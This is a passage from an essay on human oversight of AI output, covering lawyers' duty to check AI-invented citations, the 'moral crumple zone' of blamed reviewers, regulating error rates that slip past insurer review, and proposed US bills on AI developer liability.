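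Anyone can search a judgment to see whether a quotation appears in it, but finding out whether the judgment supports an argument requires reading it and understanding the law. The people who checked company reports had a similar difficulty with correctly copied figures that broke a rule.

By the break-even formula, a duty to confirm every citation seems reasonable. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, looking up a case takes two minutes, and filing an invented one costs the lawyer $10,000. If the lookup catches every invented case, it is worth doing whenever more than one citation in 1,000 is invented ($10 ÷ $10,000). Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument might take half an hour, which raises the break-even rate to 1.5%, or 3% if the lawyer notices only half of the false descriptions. These figures count only the lawyer's losses. A client appealing against a murder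 conviction has far more to lose, so the lawyer should check even at error rates well below these.

The duty to check filings is much older than ChatGPT, and over 2,000 cases show that plenty of people ignore it. Charlotin's list of these cases can't show how often the duty works, because it leaves out lawyers who find an invented case before filing. Still, it seems wasteful to rely on fear of punishment for a check that software could do. A court's filing system could automatically look up every citation and return any brief that cites a case it can't find. Lawyers could then spend their time on the harder work of checking what courts decided in the real cases.

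### When the reviewer takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people can be blamed for the failures of machines they barely control. Elish compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because they take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a crew used to monitoring it had to fly the plane themselves. Much of the blame afterwards fell on them.

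Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that requiring human review can also make a bad system look respectable. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. The requirement then reassures the public without making the algorithm safe. Suppose voters would reject a benefits system that gets 10% of cases wrong, but accept it once they hear that an official reviews each case. If the official catches 40% of the errors, 6% of cases are still wrong. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people treat oversight as a panacea.

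Jerry Lawson, quoted in eDiscovery Today, writes that a human in the loop can be less a safety mechanism than "a liability arrangement", in which the machine does the work, a person clicks "approve", and that person is named in any disciplinary opinion.

The usual reply is that a bad check should be improved. Lawson makes this argument, and asks that reviewers have enough time, a manageable number of cases, access to the system's sources and assumptions, and the authority to stop the system without being punished for the delay. Without a reviewer, people would also have nobody to explain a decision to them unless the organisation appointed someone else.

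The crumple zone also fits some reviewers much better than others. A lawyer who files invented cases usually chose the tool, could have looked up every citation and could have written the brief without AI, so it is hard to see that lawyer as a victim of the technology. An insurer's doctor with a daily quota and a few seconds per claim has far less control and deserves less of the blame. One recent ruling seems to draw a similar distinction. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said the brief had arrived at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

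Better working conditions for reviewers address Elish's concern more fully than Green's, because a reviewer with time, authority and good access to the evidence can still fail to recognise errors. Green therefore wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public approval.

### Regulating what gets through

A regulator could go further and limit the share of recommended denials that are wrong but still go out. Suppose that 5% of the denials recommended by each of two insurers' AI systems are wrong. Clinicians at the first insurer catch 70% of those errors, so 1.5% of its recommended denials go out wrongly. Clinicians at the second catch 20%, so 4% do. Both insurers could satisfy a law that only requires a clinician to decide, but the second would exceed a 2% limit. An audit could detect this. If independent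 clinicians took a random sample of 1,000 recommended denials from each insurer and re-examined those that went out, they would expect to find about 15 errors at the first and 40 at the second.

America's food-benefit programme already works roughly like this, since states will have to pay for high error rates whoever or whatever made the mistakes.

The limit should apply to the errors that reviewers miss, because those are the ones that harm people. A minimum catch rate alone could make an insurer that lets through more errors look better. If one insurer's AI is wrong 20% of the time and its clinicians catch 80% of the errors, while another's is wrong 1% of the time and its clinicians catch 40%, the first would look diligent and the second negligent, even though the first lets through errors in 4% of cases and the second in only 0.6%. The catch rate is still worth measuring because it shows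 whether clinicians can control the system. If they catch only a fifth of the errors when they have proper time and information, the insurer can't honestly claim that they do, and it would be unfair to discipline one of them for a typical miss.

Under this kind of regulation, somebody has to decide which denials were wrong, and clinicians disagree about medical necessity just as radiologists disagree about reports. An insurer that planted its own test errors would be tempted to plant easy ones, so the regulator or an outside auditor would have to supply them. A small clinic may not handle 1,000 cases in a year. Even 1,000 cases without an error are compatible, by the rule of three, with a catastrophic error in one case out of 333, so actions that could kill someone would still need approval beforehand.

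A limit on errors that get past review also does not help a patient find out why an insurer denied coverage. Such a limit would replace the assumption that having a reviewer makes a system safe, but people would still need the right to an explanation and an appeal.

### Liability for developers

Rules about reviewers can leave out the developer, even when it is best placed to prevent the errors. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same AI system, and one flaw costs each of them $1,200 a year. The developer could fix it for $100,000 and save its customers $1.2 million a year, but no single firm would save enough to justify paying for the repair. The developer might fix the flaw anyway to keep its customers, but it has much less reason to if the losses fall on outsiders, such as patients or suppliers, who never chose the system.

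Making developers pay for harm would give them that reason. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the newsletter Transformer describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability seems to fit an agent that sends the police a false tip better than a chatbot that invents a case for the lawyer using it. The draft has one Republican backer and is not law.

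Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would move liability the other way. It would protect developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about how the systems work and where they fail. The professional would remain responsible for the advice. This is reasonable for an error that a competent professional should notice, such as a citation to a case that doesn't exist, but harder to defend for an error that most competent professionals would miss, because it holds the professional liable for a fault in the developer's system.

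If developers paid for every error, their customers would have less reason to check the output. Courts could split the cost according to what each side could have prevented, but they would need to know how often the AI makes the error and how often a careful reviewer catches it.
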